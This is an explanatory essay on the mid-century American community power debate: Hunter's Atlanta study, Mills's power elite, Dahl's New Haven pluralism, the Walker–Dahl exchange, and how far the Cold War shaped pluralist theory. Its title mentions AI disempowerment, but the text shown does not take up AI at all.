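# The Community Power Debate: Its Ideological Stakes, Its Decline, and Its Lessons for Measuring AI Disempowerment

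## What was the community power debate?

The community power debate was a dispute among American sociologists and political scientists over who held power in American towns and cities and how researchers could find out. It began in 1953, when the sociologist Floyd Hunter published a book about Atlanta, and ran into the 1970s. Scholars on one side found that a small and fairly unified group, usually from business, dominated important decisions. Their opponents found many groups, each strong on some issues and weak on others.

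Before Hunter made local power his main subject, a few researchers had written about it in passing. The best known were Robert and Helen Lynd, whose books of 1929 and 1937 described Muncie, Indiana, under the name "Middletown", as a town controlled by its business class.

### Hunter in Atlanta

Hunter came to the question from social work. He had run a neighborhood club for poor boys in Atlanta until 1948, when his employers fired him for letting Henry Wallace, a former vice president then running for president, use a room for a speech against segregation. He went to graduate school in sociology and returned to Atlanta for his dissertation, which became *Community Power Structure* (1953). He was puzzled that policies on important local matters "seem to appear suddenly", while most citizens had no idea who had thought of them or who stood behind them.

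The fullest summary of his procedure comes from a partisan. G. William Domhoff, in *Atlanta*, defends Hunter and has spent a career on the same side of the argument. The steps were these:

1. Hunter gathered lists of leaders in business, government, civic work and "society" from the Chamber of Commerce, the League of Women Voters, the Community Council and local informants. The lists held 175 names.
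2. A panel of 14 people who knew the city well, mostly professionals, picked out the top leaders. Hunter kept the 40 with the most votes.
3. He interviewed 27 of the 40. He asked whom they thought most important, how well they knew the others, and what the two biggest issues before the city were.
4. He put most of the same questions to 34 leaders of the black community and to 14 planners and welfare workers.

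The 27 largely agreed with the panel. Only five people outside the list received four or more nominations, and Hunter added them to it.

Most of the people he interviewed believed that a few men held power in Atlanta, mostly owners, top executives and lawyers of the biggest banks, stores and other businesses. These men lived in the same neighborhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. A majority of those interviewed named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the most important leader. But 21 of the 27 would have picked the chairman of the electric utility to head a new policy committee because, according to Domhoff, the Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs.

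Hunter also traced how a policy got started. Someone raised an idea among friends over lunch or at a club. If they liked it, they tried it out on businessmen from other circles and then in one of two private discussion groups. They might then form a committee and speak privately to the newspaper. If the backers expected resistance from the public or from voluntary associations, they often dropped the idea. Otherwise the Chamber of Commerce or a civic body proposed it in public, and the lower ranks of the city's organizations carried it out.

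Hunter wrote, "I doubt seriously that power forms a single pyramid", though critics often took him to mean that one tight clique ran everything. He described several overlapping "crowds" of businessmen, with different men taking the lead on different matters. These men shared a set of priorities. Of 26 leaders who named the city's two main issues, 23 named a plan for the growth of central Atlanta. Black leaders named better schools and housing.

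### Mills and the national elite

Three years later C. Wright Mills, a sociologist at Columbia University, made a comparable claim about the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956). Mills held that the leaders of the big corporations, the executive branch of the federal government and the military made the decisions of national consequence. These leaders had often attended the same schools and belonged to the same clubs, and they moved between the three hierarchies. He put Congress and the interest groups at a middle level of power and most citizens below it, in a mass with little means of acting together.

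Mills did not describe a conspiracy, and he thought members of the elite were often unsure of their own role. He also avoided the Marxist phrase "ruling class". According to Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, Mills thought the phrase assumed that an economic class had turned its wealth into political power, a claim that researchers had to demonstrate.

Although Mills did not study a particular city, his book became part of the community power debate because Hunter's best-known critic responded to both men together.

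### Dahl's test

That critic was Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), Dahl began with the popular belief that "they" run things. He thought the belief had an unfair advantage, because its holders could put it in a form "virtually impossible to disprove". If the visible leaders of a town turn out not to be a ruling elite, a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them. If those leaders do not qualify either, the believer can suggest another group behind them, and so on without end.

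Dahl therefore set out a proper test. The researcher must first say exactly who belongs to the supposed elite, then collect a fair sample of important decisions on which that group disagreed with other groups. The claim that this elite rules holds only if it regularly got its way.

The middle requirement matters most because a group can get what it wants without having the power to overcome opposition. Suppose bankers, unions and shopkeepers all want a new bridge, and the city builds it. This doesn't show whether the bankers could have got the bridge if others had opposed it. Dahl also warned against inferring that a group rules from its resources alone, since its members may disagree or not bother to use them. He also warned against assuming that a group that dominates one kind of decision, such as land use, dominates others, such as schools, where it may have little influence.

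In a passage that Domhoff quotes with some irritation, Dahl called it "a remarkable and indeed astounding fact" that neither Mills nor Hunter had seriously tried to examine a set of specific cases. Critics in the 1960s replied that Dahl's test missed nondecisions, which are demands that are suppressed before they reach an open decision.

### New Haven

Dahl then tried the approach in New Haven, Connecticut, where he lived. He opened *Who Governs?* (1961) by asking who actually governs where nearly every adult may vote but people have very unequal shares of wealth, knowledge, social position and access to officials. In 1957 New Haven's fifty largest property owners, most of them corporations, made up less than one-sixteenth of one percent of taxpayers but held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. In 1949 more than one in five New Haven families had an income below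 $1,000.

Dahl broke the large question into smaller ones. Do people who have more of one resource also have more of the others? Do the same people make every kind of decision? Do leaders form a united group, or do they bargain and fight with one another? Do they respond to the wealthy few or to the many who vote?

Dahl's answer was partly historical. Before 1840, he wrote, a tiny patrician elite had the highest social standing, the best education, most of the wealth and the public offices at the same time, a pattern he called cumulative inequality. Manufacturers then took over the wealth and many leading positions, while the old families kept their social standing. After them came politicians from immigrant, working-class families, whom Dahl called "ex-plebes". They had neither money nor rank, but voters liked them and elected them, and office brought city jobs and influence over what the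 government did. By the 1950s these advantages were still unequally distributed, but the same people no longer held all of them. Dahl called this a system of "dispersed inequalities".

The other part came from recent decisions on urban redevelopment, the public schools and the parties' nominations for office. Dahl and his assistants reconstructed these decisions to find out who had got proposals adopted or had blocked the proposals of others. Each area mostly had its own leaders. The mayor was one of the few people with influence across all three, and business leaders did not dominate. Ordinary citizens rarely took a direct part, but in Dahl's account they had indirect influence, because politicians who wanted to win the next election considered how voters were likely to react.

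Dahl concluded that New Haven had a pluralist system, with many sets of leaders who drew on different resources, but he wrote that this system was "a long way from achieving the goal of political equality".

### Three ways to find the powerful

By 1961 researchers had three main methods, and much of the later argument was about which to use. To see how the methods differ, suppose a city council votes six to three to clear a block of old houses for a downtown parking garage.

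Researchers using the **positional method** list the people who hold the top posts in major institutions and look at their backgrounds and connections to see whether one group holds more than its share of the posts. Mills relied largely on this kind of evidence. In the garage case, the researcher would list the nine council members with their occupations and directorships, but not how each member voted. The researcher might notice that five of the nine sit on the boards of downtown firms.

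In the **reputational method**, which Hunter used, the researcher asks informed people who the powerful are and notes which names come up most often. For the garage, the researcher would ask well-placed residents whose support such a project needs. They might name a department store owner who holds no office and never came to the meeting.

Researchers using the decisional method, as Dahl did in New Haven, reconstruct particular decisions from documents and interviews, noting who proposed what, who objected and who prevailed. In a dispute over a garage, for example, they might find that the merchants' association backed it and that the tenants opposed it and lost. They would then examine the school budget and other disputes to see whether the merchants won those too.

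Domhoff sums up the three as "who sits?", "who stands out?" and "who wins?".

The methods rested on two ideas of power. Dahl defined power by its exercise: A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. Many of his opponents followed the German sociologist Max Weber, who had treated power as a chance of getting one's way, which a person can have without using it. In *Interdisciplinary Variations in the Perception of Power*, Dickens, Lacy and colleagues (1976) pointed out that scholars' definitions of power tended to go with their methods, and their methods with their findings. They also noted that the scholars who found elites were mostly sociologists and those who found pluralism were mostly political scientists, though there were plenty of exceptions.

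### Who stood where, and what "elitist" meant

Dahl was the leading pluralist, supported by Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, younger political scientists who had worked with him at Yale. Hunter and Mills were the leading figures on the other side, and Domhoff, a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, argued for their position from the late 1960s. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who raised the problem of nondecisions in a 1962 article, belonged to neither camp. Stone (2006), who wrote two later studies of Atlanta, described the article as a third way and noted that Bachrach and Baratz did not defend Hunter's method. They and their followers became known as neo-elitists.

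Hunter and Mills were usually called "elitists", a misleading label because both men strongly disapproved of the elite rule they had found. In this debate, an elitist is a scholar who *finds* that an elite rules. Domhoff complains that pluralists used the word as a term of abuse, which linked the two Americans to European theorists of the early twentieth century who thought elite rule inevitable and, in some cases, opposed extending the vote. Some writers preferred "stratificationist", from social stratification, the ranking of people into classes. "Pluralist" also names a finding, and a pluralist could think, as Dahl did, that American cities fell well short of political equality.

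### An outline to 1980

- **1953:** Hunter publishes his study of Atlanta.
- **1956:** Mills publishes *The Power Elite*.
- **1958:** Dahl sets out his test for the existence of a ruling elite.
- **1960:** Polsby and Wolfinger criticize the reputational method in separate articles, and Polsby proposes a "pluralist alternative".
- **1961:** Dahl publishes the New Haven study.
- **1962:** Bachrach and Baratz publish "Two Faces of Power", on the power to keep issues from being decided.
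- **1964:** M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist, publishes a new study of Atlanta.
- **1967:** Domhoff publishes *Who Rules America?*, a study of national power in the line of Mills.
- **1976:** Clarence Stone publishes a study of twenty years of urban renewal in Atlanta.
- **1978:** Domhoff publishes a reanalysis of New Haven.
- **1980:** Hunter publishes a second book on Atlanta, and Polsby a new edition of his attack on the elitists.

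Accounts differ on when the debate ended. According to the encyclopedia article *Community Power Studies*, it peaked in the 1960s and 1970s and then receded. Paul Schumaker, a political scientist who studied Lawrence, Kansas, in the 1980s, puts the end later. In a preface to the reissue of *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power* (1991), he wrote that the distribution of power was the central concern of scholars of local politics from the early 1950s through the 1980s.

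The debate produced a large literature for such a narrow subject. Around 1970 the sociologists James Curtis and John Petras counted more than six hundred publications, most by political scientists and sociologists and most from the previous fifteen years or so. More than eighty were attempts to describe the whole structure of power in a particular community. Hundreds of others were critiques of method, attempts to refine the concepts, studies of narrower parts of local politics, and reviews of other work in the field.

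## Why did a finding about one city count as a verdict on American democracy?

Hunter studied Atlanta and Dahl studied New Haven, but many readers took both books as evidence about the United States as a whole. Dahl encouraged this reading in *Who Governs?* by asking what Americans' nearly unanimous belief in democracy and equality could mean in a country with such large differences in wealth and education.

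The reasoning that connected a city to the country ran roughly as follows:

1. Most citizens take little part in politics.
2. Democracy in a large modern society must therefore rest on competition among leaders and groups, whom citizens control mainly by voting.
3. If a single group makes all the important decisions, there is no real competition, and the system is not democratic.
4. American cities are small versions of the American political system, so one city can serve as a test case.

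Each step can fail, and the last is the weakest.

### Citizens who take little part

In an older view, democracy worked like a New England town meeting. Informed citizens discussed public questions, and officials carried out what the majority decided. In *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy* (1966), the political scientist Jack Walker called this the "classical" theory. Its defenders also hoped that taking part in public affairs would make people wiser and more responsible.

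By the 1950s survey researchers had found few citizens of this kind. Dahl (1966) summed up their work in *Further Reflections on "The Elitist Theory of Democracy"*, writing that a rather large fraction of American adults barely took part in politics and a small proportion took part a great deal. Other surveys were more troubling. In one study of two cities, at least 96 percent of several hundred registered voters agreed that democracy was the best form of government, but support was much weaker for particular liberties, such as free speech for unpopular people.

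These findings mattered because European theorists such as Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto had argued that popular rule was impossible. Democracies had since failed in Italy, Germany and Spain. Anyone who defined democracy as rule by active and informed citizens now seemed to concede the argument to democracy's enemies.

But the surveys described one period and did not show that low participation was permanent. Walker pointed out that Americans had voted at higher rates in the nineteenth century, when they had less schooling and worse communications. He also cited studies that found much more cynicism about politics in some towns than in others. If participation depends on time and place, a theory of democracy should not treat low participation as a fixed limit.

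### Democracy as competition

In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the best-known definition of democracy that does not require active citizens. He described democracy as a method for reaching political decisions in which individuals get the power to decide "by means of a competitive struggle for the people's vote". The political scientist David Ricci later made Schumpeter a central figure in *Democracy attenuated* (1970), an article on what Ricci called the process theory of democracy.

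Under the process theory, a system is democratic if leaders and groups compete fairly for power, whatever the outcomes. The political scientist David Truman gave organized groups a large part in this competition. As Dickens and colleagues describe the pluralist version, a few people always hold more power than others, but democracy survives because these elites have different interests, compete with one another and must answer to voters. People whose interests the system neglects can form their own group.

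Dahl's version was more careful. In *Politics, Economics and Welfare* (1953), he and the economist Charles Lindblom treated democracy as a goal that no country had reached. The goal included political equality, which they defined as no citizen's preferences counting for more than another's. They called the main process for approaching the goal polyarchy, from the Greek for rule by many.

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl gave eight conditions that a perfectly democratic organization would meet. Three concern the vote: every member votes, each vote has the same weight, and the option with the most votes wins. Two concern what happens beforehand: any member can add an option to the list, and all members have identical information. After the vote, the winning options must replace the losing ones, and officials' orders must be carried out. The last condition extends popular control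 to decisions made between elections. Dahl thought that no organization with more than a handful of people had ever met all eight. He called systems that met them to a relatively high degree "polyarchies."

Each condition is a matter of degree, so a city can do well on one and badly on another. Dahl did not score New Haven on them, but the description in *Who Governs?* allows a rough attempt. Officials counted votes honestly, apart from occasional manipulation of absentee ballots, so the city would come close to the top on equal weight. It would do much worse on equal information. The average adult had finished the ninth grade, and the share of adults who had attended college ranged from nearly half in one ward to only one in thirty in another.

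A pluralist could accept a great deal of inequality and still call a city democratic, because polyarchy requires only that democratic conditions be met to a fairly high degree. Pluralists also argued that inequality did less harm to democracy when it was dispersed, as in Dahl's New Haven. A few owners could hold much of the city's real estate without controlling its government, as long as people with little property could win elections and use the powers of office.

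In Dahl's account of polyarchy, elections and continuous competition increased the number and variety of minorities whose wishes leaders had to consider, but did not produce majority rule. According to *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse 1982), a study of how Dahl's theory changed, the contrast that mattered to Dahl was between government by *a minority* and government by *minorities*.

But citizens doing little does not show that competition among leaders is enough for democracy. Two parties can fight hard over who gets city jobs while agreeing to leave slum housing alone, which gives voters no choice about slum housing. The rivals may also shape what voters want. Dahl recognized this problem, and his answer explains why it mattered so much whether leaders formed a single group.

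### What a ruling group would refute

*Who Governs?* contains a thought experiment about why it matters who leads a city. If the leaders in every field of city politics were the same people, or came from the same class, and agreed on what they wanted, citizens would hear one account of each policy, and the leaders could pool their money, offices and contacts to win support for it. An election would mostly record opinions that the leaders themselves had spread. If the leaders instead differed from one field to another, disagreed and had to seek votes, citizens could hear several sides, and leaders would counter one another's pressure.

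For Dahl, elections checked leaders only if the leaders were divided. If Hunter's claim about Atlanta was true of American politics in general, then voters did not have the indirect influence that pluralists relied on.

Dahl also explained what each picture implied for reform, an important question during the Cold War. If politicians were only servants of an upper class, elections were unlikely to bring much peaceful change. Change would have to wait for new technology, a different organization of industry, or revolution. But if an elected mayor could hold a governing coalition together, reformers or even radicals might win office and alter the distribution of wealth and education.

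Finding a ruling group counts against democracy, but failing to find one does not establish democracy. *Community Power Studies* describes a lasting tendency to treat pluralism, in practice, as the absence of control by a small, cohesive elite. This is a much weaker claim than saying that politics is open to everyone. Dahl recognized the difference in an essay of the 1960s, where he asked whether a believer in democracy could be satisfied with the American system "simply because it is not an oligarchy".

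Robert Presthus, a political scientist who had studied local decisions himself, objected that sociologists had found monopoly and called it elitism, while political scientists had found "oligopoly but defined it in more honorific terms as pluralism" (quoted in Rice 1982, *Who Rules in Local Communities*). An oligopoly is a market with a few sellers. Buyers are usually better off than they would be under a monopoly, but they still choose from what a few firms decide to offer. On this view, the two sides had seen fairly similar things, and much of their disagreement was over whether a few competing leadership groups counted as democracy.

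### From one city to the nation

At the start of his book, Dahl wrote that he could only "explore" the question because "one cannot do more by concentrating on one community". He thought New Haven worth studying because it had most of the equalities and inequalities that interested him.

A single case can refute a universal claim. One city without a ruling business elite refutes the claim that such an elite runs every American city, and Hunter's Atlanta, if he described it correctly, refutes the claim that no city has one. Neither case shows how common its pattern is. Dahl conceded that some communities seemed to have had hidden business rule in the past and that some might still have it. So Hunter could have been right about Atlanta and Dahl about New Haven, and the sensible next step would have been to find out how many cities resembled each. Instead, the two sides mostly went on defending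 their own cases.

A large sample of cities would have helped with that question, but it would not have justified conclusions about the nation. City governments do not make foreign policy or decide how large the army should be, and Mills's *The Power Elite* was about decisions on that scale. Mills placed interest groups at a middle level of power and never claimed that the national elite cared who ran the New Haven schools, so a New Haven full of competing groups is compatible with his theory.

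Inferring a national elite from local ones can also be a mistake. Even if every city had its own tight business elite, the nation could still be pluralist, provided the bankers of Atlanta, the manufacturers of Detroit and the oilmen of Houston wanted different things from Congress and regularly defeated one another.

Cities also depend on decisions made elsewhere. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy and other European scholars warned against studying a town as if it governed itself. *Community Power Studies* lists outside influences such as how a country divides money and duties between levels of government, how towns compete for business, and where the boundary falls between a city and its suburbs. In some countries and periods, business has little reason to take an interest in local politics.

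This complicates one of Dahl's main findings. He thought it a paradox that New Haven's businessmen had so much money and standing but limited direct influence on local government. They may have been weak in city politics, or the city may have controlled little that they wanted, or they may already have had what they wanted from the state or from Washington. It is hard to distinguish these explanations by studying decisions inside New Haven.

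Manley (1983) notes in *Neo-Pluralism* that pluralists often studied local communities, while much of the leading work on elites was about the national power structure. To that extent, the two sides were studying different things.

### Two readings of the inactive citizen

*Who Governs?* reports that New Haven had a small body of active professionals in politics and a great body of inactive citizens. Nobody disputed this, but the disagreement over democracy shows up most clearly in how people interpreted it.

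Suppose a factory worker votes for mayor but has never been to a school board meeting and doesn't know who runs the redevelopment program. Dahl considered this normal. He called the ordinary citizen *homo civicus* and said that such a person was "not, by nature, a political animal". For a worker who wants a better life, earning more, buying insurance or moving to another neighborhood usually makes more sense than attending meetings. The worker may become active if the city threatens to tear down the house, and will probably lose interest again afterward. Meanwhile, politicians who want the worker's vote try to guess what would lose it. On this view, the city has a sensible division of labor in which a few people specialize in politics.

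Dahl's ally Nelson Polsby warned researchers against assuming that quiet people in the poorer parts of a town had unexpressed grievances. Researchers who assume this may only be assigning middle-class values to people who do not share them. Polsby had a point, because a researcher who can attribute any unexpressed wish to people can find oppression anywhere.

Some writers went further and considered inactivity useful. In *Voting* (1954), a study of Elmira, New York, Bernard Berelson and colleagues wrote that lack of interest by some people "is not without its benefits", because extreme interest tends to go with extreme partisanship. The sociologist James Petras, whom Dickens and colleagues cite, accused pluralists of valuing apathy as a buffer against mass movements.

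But the factory worker might stay away for other reasons. Perhaps an earlier complaint got nowhere, or the employer dislikes troublemakers. Perhaps both parties offer the same thing on housing, or nobody has told the worker that the city could do something about the landlord. In each case the worker has a complaint but no useful way to act on it. Walker thought political scientists had neglected such causes and had hardly studied how the police, social workers or private intimidation affected people's willingness to take part.

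His strongest example was black Americans. He wrote that reading their low participation as satisfaction overlooked the violent repression that had kept them out of ordinary politics. By 1966 this was difficult to dispute, because years of civil rights protest had shown that their earlier quiet was not contentment.

Counting who votes and who attends meetings cannot separate the two explanations, because contented people and excluded people can be equally inactive. But if an obstacle goes away, such as a threat of violence or the lack of any organization to join, excluded people should become more active, while contented people should mostly stay as they were.

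In 1953 Dahl and Lindblom wrote that the important question was whether citizens had the opportunity, in a "realistic rather than legalistic sense", to exert control when they wished to. They named income, wealth and education among the things that made opportunity unequal. By that standard, New Haven's gaps in income and schooling count against the city even if its poorest and least educated residents never complained.

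### Walker against Dahl

In June 1966 the *American Political Science Review* printed Walker's article and Dahl's reply one after the other. Walker attacked what he called the "elitist theory of democracy", a label he took from the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset. He applied it to Lipset, Dahl, Truman and others who, in his view, relied on competing leaders to keep a passive public safe. The label is confusing because most people in the community power debate used "elitist" for Dahl's opponents.

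Walker's main charge was that these writers had lowered the standard for democracy. He argued that the classical theory prescribed an ideal society, so showing that no real country matched it could not refute it. In his view, political scientists who adjusted the theory to fit the facts replaced its goals with stability and efficiency. They lost the idea, which he found in John Stuart Mill, that a government should improve the people who live under it. He feared that political scientists would become "sophisticated apologists for the existing political order".

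He also thought the theory led to poor research. Its adherents credited skillful politicians with most political change and tended to see mass movements as dangerous. But American presidents and mayors are so constrained that they rarely make bold changes. Walker doubted that one could explain laws such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 without the movements that pressed for them. To show what his colleagues had ignored, he went through the titles of articles in the *Review* from 1906 to 1963. One contained the word "violence" and none contained "force", while forty-nine articles dealt with governmental reorganization.

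Dahl objected to nearly all of this. He denied that there was a single elitist theory. He argued that if believing leaders carry great weight in large countries made someone an elitist theorist, then Marx, Lenin, Mills and Walker himself would all qualify. He also pointed out that Walker had supported a harsh description of the theory by quoting another of its critics.

His more important argument was that explaining something does not mean approving of it. A political scientist can ask how a democracy survives when many citizens are inactive without wanting them to be inactive. Dahl called American rates of participation "deplorably low" and wanted them to rise, particularly among those who took part least. But he did not think every increase was good. Voting rose rapidly in the last years of Germany's Weimar Republic, just before the Nazi dictatorship.

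Dahl then asked which of three things Walker was rejecting: the survey evidence, the explanations for it, or the idea that the situation was desirable. If Walker rejected only the last, Dahl agreed with him. He added that the United States would probably come well down a ranking of democracies by his own eight conditions.

Dahl was also more persuasive on a smaller point. Walker had speculated that high crime or suicide rates might go with low voting, as signs of frustration that politics failed to absorb. At Dahl's request, Edward Tufte compared the American states and found that suicide rates were slightly higher where more people voted, with a correlation of 0.24 for presidential elections. Dahl did not test the claim about crime because reported crime rates were too unreliable. The result is evidence against Walker's guess about suicide but has little bearing on his argument about exclusion.

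It is harder to say whether Dahl had kept description and approval apart. Krouse, who read the earlier books closely, mostly sided with the critics, but he credited Dahl with keeping popular sovereignty and political equality as ideals, whereas Schumpeter had simply redefined democracy. Yet in the *Preface*, after saying that he would not judge whether the American system was desirable, Dahl praised it for giving active groups a hearing, which he called "no mean thing".

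Krouse's other evidence is stronger. In the same book, Dahl argued that poorer Americans tended to be both less active and more authoritarian, and that polyarchy might decline if greater activity brought authoritarian people into politics. The choice then seemed to be between polyarchy and dictatorship, with little room for a fuller democracy. Dahl offered this as a conjecture, and I see no reason to doubt that he disliked low participation. Still, the *Preface* gave readers more reasons to leave participation low than to raise it.

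Dahl's later work supports this reading. In *After the Revolution?* (1970) he argued for neighborhood government and workers' control of firms. In 1976 he and Lindblom wrote that making American polyarchy more democratic would require redistributing wealth and income.

### One standard, two verdicts

In a 1971 book, David Ricci argued that the elitists and the pluralists were closer than they thought. As Rice reports the argument, both claimed "to occupy the Center and serve its Liberalism", which was partly why scholarship had reached an impasse. They shared a liberal standard of democracy, in which many groups compete and no single one dominates, but disagreed over whether America met it. Pluralists concluded from New Haven that it more or less did, while elitists concluded from Atlanta that Americans "deceive ourselves into unwarranted complacency" by calling their politics substantially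 democratic, in Ricci's words as quoted by Dickens and colleagues.

Hunter's study of one city caused such alarm partly because his critics agreed with him that rule by one group was undemocratic. With a different idea of democracy, they could have accepted his findings and denied that they mattered. Instead, they had to show either that his facts were wrong or that Atlanta was unusual, and they mostly disputed his facts.

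Ricci's remedy was a new theory of community power that did not rely on the process theory. Walker, who is hard to place in either of Ricci's camps, had already abandoned the standard they shared. He thought a city where most people took no part in governing themselves was a poor sort of democracy, even if Dahl was right about every decision in New Haven.

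## How much did the Cold War shape the pluralist side?

The pluralists' favorable view of American democracy was useful to the United States during the Cold War. Communists had long argued that elections in capitalist countries disguised rule by the rich, and Lenin called a democratic republic the best possible political shell for capitalism. Soviet propagandists could cite Hunter's claim that a few businessmen ran Atlanta as evidence for this argument, and Americans could answer with Dahl's finding that no single group ran New Haven.

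Some critics and historians have concluded that the Cold War helped to produce pluralism. This could mean that anti-communism made universities, foundations and readers friendlier to pluralists than to their opponents, or that it led pluralists to understate how concentrated power was. The first claim is easier to show, but it is weak evidence for the second, because people can welcome a correct conclusion for political reasons.

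Some political scientists openly wanted their work to help liberal democracy. In 1949 David Easton, a political theorist at the University of Chicago, warned that liberalism faced "eclipse" and urged liberals to become realists who studied how to put their principles into practice. David Truman, the leading theorist of interest groups, worried about what would happen if groups stopped accepting the "rules of the game". In *The Governmental Process* (1951) he cited the new organizations of black Americans, especially in the South, as an example of groups that might bring conflict without offering much basis for settling it peacefully. Theorists concerned with stability could easily become suspicious of people who had good reasons to disrupt it.

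### Merelman's study of Yale

In *Pluralism at Yale* (2003), Richard Merelman tried to connect pluralist theory with the lives of the people who developed it. He studied Yale's political science department from 1955 to 1970 and interviewed many of its members. He described pluralism as a mainly optimistic theory that helped support the American political regime. He also wrote about McCarthyism, the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War, and about how political events contributed to the decline of pluralism at Yale.

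Outside events may have helped pluralism rise as well as fall. But the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War changed both the mood and the evidence, so a scholar who gave up pluralism after seeing what black Southerners had to risk to be heard was responding to facts.

In a review of *Pluralism at Yale*, Rogers Smith (2004) noted that Merelman had been a doctoral student at Yale in the period he wrote about, which made the project look personal. Merelman knew this, and Smith thought he had overcompensated, making the book "if anything, excessively scholarly". Smith defended the close study of a single department as serious research, but complained that Merelman had not taken it far enough.

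A single department, however, is a poor basis for judging the Cold War's influence. Every American department worked under the Cold War in these years, including Columbia's sociology department, where Mills taught. Anyone who thinks the Cold War led Yale to pluralism has to explain why it did not lead Mills to the same view.

The interviews are also limited because people may not know why a theory once convinced them, and Merelman was asking about work from decades earlier. His claim that pluralism supported the regime is about the theory's effects, so it could be true even if every statement in *Who Governs?* was accurate.

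Dahl explained the department's rise differently in an interview with Polsby, published in the oral history collection *Political Science in America* (Baer, Jewell and Sigelman 1991). He credited accidents of hiring, sympathetic administrators, and colleagues who thought their own graduate training inadequate and wanted more systematic empirical research. Dahl spent a year studying calculus and another studying statistics. According to Polsby, Yale came first when the American Council on Education began rating political science departments. Dahl's explanation leaves out the Cold War, but successful people seldom credit the political climate for their success, so the omission is weak evidence that the Cold War did not matter.

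### Who paid for the research

Funders certainly promoted behavioralism, the movement to study observable political behavior with scientific methods. One important funder was the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a private body that distributed research money. In the SSRC's *Early Cold War Research and the Enduring Relevance Question*, the political scientist Michael Desch describes the Council's role. In 1948 the Harvard sociologist Talcott Parsons wrote a long report for the Council on how to make the social sciences more scientific and useful to officials waging the Cold War.

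The Council never published the report, so it is weaker evidence of a direct link between the Cold War and the new methods than it seems. Reviewers rejected several revisions because they doubted Parsons's comparison with the natural sciences and his confidence that basic research would eventually prove practical. Parsons didn't want scholars to work on immediate policy problems, partly because outsiders could then put pressure on them.

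Desch argues that behavioralism eventually made political science less useful to policymakers. He cites a count of almost a thousand articles in leading political science journals from 1959 to 1969, of which one touched on Vietnam and about 6 percent analyzed policy. If the funders wanted help with foreign policy, they got little of it. Desch's evidence mostly concerns the study of foreign countries, so it has little bearing on whether they got a different kind of help, in the form of flattering accounts of American institutions.

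Heinz Eulau's oral history interview shows how the Council's money could affect a study. Eulau, who later taught at Stanford, had applied to the Council's Committee on Political Behavior for money to study urban and rural politics in Ohio. In June 1955 the committee gathered about twenty-five applicants for two days to compete for what Eulau remembered as $100,000 to $125,000. David Truman, the committee's chairman, sent Eulau and three other men into the next room and told them to work out a joint proposal. They barely knew one another, and each had wanted to study a different topic in a different state.

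They eventually got $50,000 or $60,000 to interview legislators in four states, and the project became *The Legislative System* (1962). They had also wanted to interview lobbyists, constituents and party politicians, but the Council would not pay for that. When critics later said that they had "failed" to interview constituents, Eulau objected to the word.

The Council chose the general subject and pushed the four researchers toward a comparative design. Its budget also determined whose views they recorded, which influenced the evidence. But Eulau did not describe anyone telling them what to find. Nothing he described depended on the Cold War, and a tight budget would have had the same effect before it began.

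The funding of the New Haven research is less clear. The project was large, with 46 long interviews with people who took part in important decisions, three sample surveys, and voting data and historical records going back more than a century, according to a memoir of Dahl (American Philosophical Society, 2018). Graduate students did much of the interviewing, and students in Dahl's seminar wrote detailed studies of particular events.

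Dahl did not name a sponsor when he discussed the project with Polsby, but he said the idea became clear to him during a year at "the center", the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences in California. The Ford Foundation had set up the Center in 1954. Foundation money therefore gave Dahl time to plan the study, but this does not show that anyone at the foundation cared who ran New Haven. Foundations and federal agencies also spent a great deal on urban renewal and social programs in New Haven, but that money was not for Dahl's research.

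### The loyalty investigations

From the late 1940s, congressional committees and state legislatures questioned professors about Communist ties. Universities dismissed some of them, and the American Association of University Professors was slow to defend them. A philosophy instructor who had taught Dahl at the University of Washington later lost a job over Communist activities, though Dahl remembered that the university eventually took the instructor back.

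A young scholar therefore had a reason to avoid conclusions that sounded Communist, and "businessmen run this city" could sound Communist even from someone with no sympathy for the Soviet Union. This caution is hard to trace because studies that people were afraid to begin don't appear in bibliographies.

Hunter and Mills both published their books during the Cold War, which is some evidence against a very strong effect. Hunter's came out in 1953, when Senator Joseph McCarthy was near the height of his influence and Hunter had only recently finished his doctorate. Mills was openly on the left, and by 1960 he was defending the Cuban revolution in print, but he still held his post at Columbia when he died in 1962. He may have faced pressure, but his case shows that a professor could publish the radical conclusion and keep his job, at least if he was already well known.

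Hunter was fired over the Wallace speech, but this happened before he began his research. Wallace opposed the government's policy toward the Soviet Union as well as segregation, so the Cold War may have played a part in the firing. Domhoff emphasizes segregation, and notes that Hunter had warned the "mildly liberal" people who hired him that he would be frank about it. Hunter later put himself into his book as "Joe Cratchett", a welfare worker who served under the "second echelon" of the city's power structure.

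If anything, being fired pushed Hunter toward an elitist conclusion. A few well-placed people had punished him for a political decision, and a few years later he reported that a few such people ran the city. Domhoff treats the firing as part of Hunter's education about power, and it probably was. But anyone who suspects Dahl of finding what suited his politics should suspect the same of Hunter.

Pluralists disliked McCarthyism. In a 1959 article, David Truman called it a threat to the presumption of innocence and the right to dissent, and was disturbed that leading citizens had been slow to resist it. In *The Liberal Dilemma*, a history of liberals under attack in these years, Jonathan Michaels argues that liberals' pragmatism and political pluralism made their response weak and defensive. Michaels is writing about a broader outlook than Dahl's theory of city politics, but his argument reverses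 the usual one, in which the Red Scare shaped pluralism.

The Red Scare probably did affect pluralist theory in one way. McCarthy's large popular following gave pluralists like David Truman another reason to count on responsible leaders, more than on an aroused public, to protect democracy.

### A former socialist

Dahl's own politics do not fit the picture of a Cold War apologist very well. In his dissertation, finished in June 1940, he set out five or six requirements of a democratic order and tested socialist programs against them. He hoped at the time that the United States would go through a second New Deal and move toward democratic socialism.

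Dahl had also seen companies use force. In the 1930s he worked for the National Labor Relations Board, the New Deal agency that protected workers' right to organize. One of its cases concerned Weirton Steel, which refused to bargain with its workers and had them beaten up. He recalled that the company's "hoods" openly followed him and a colleague back to their hotel and rode up in the elevator with them.

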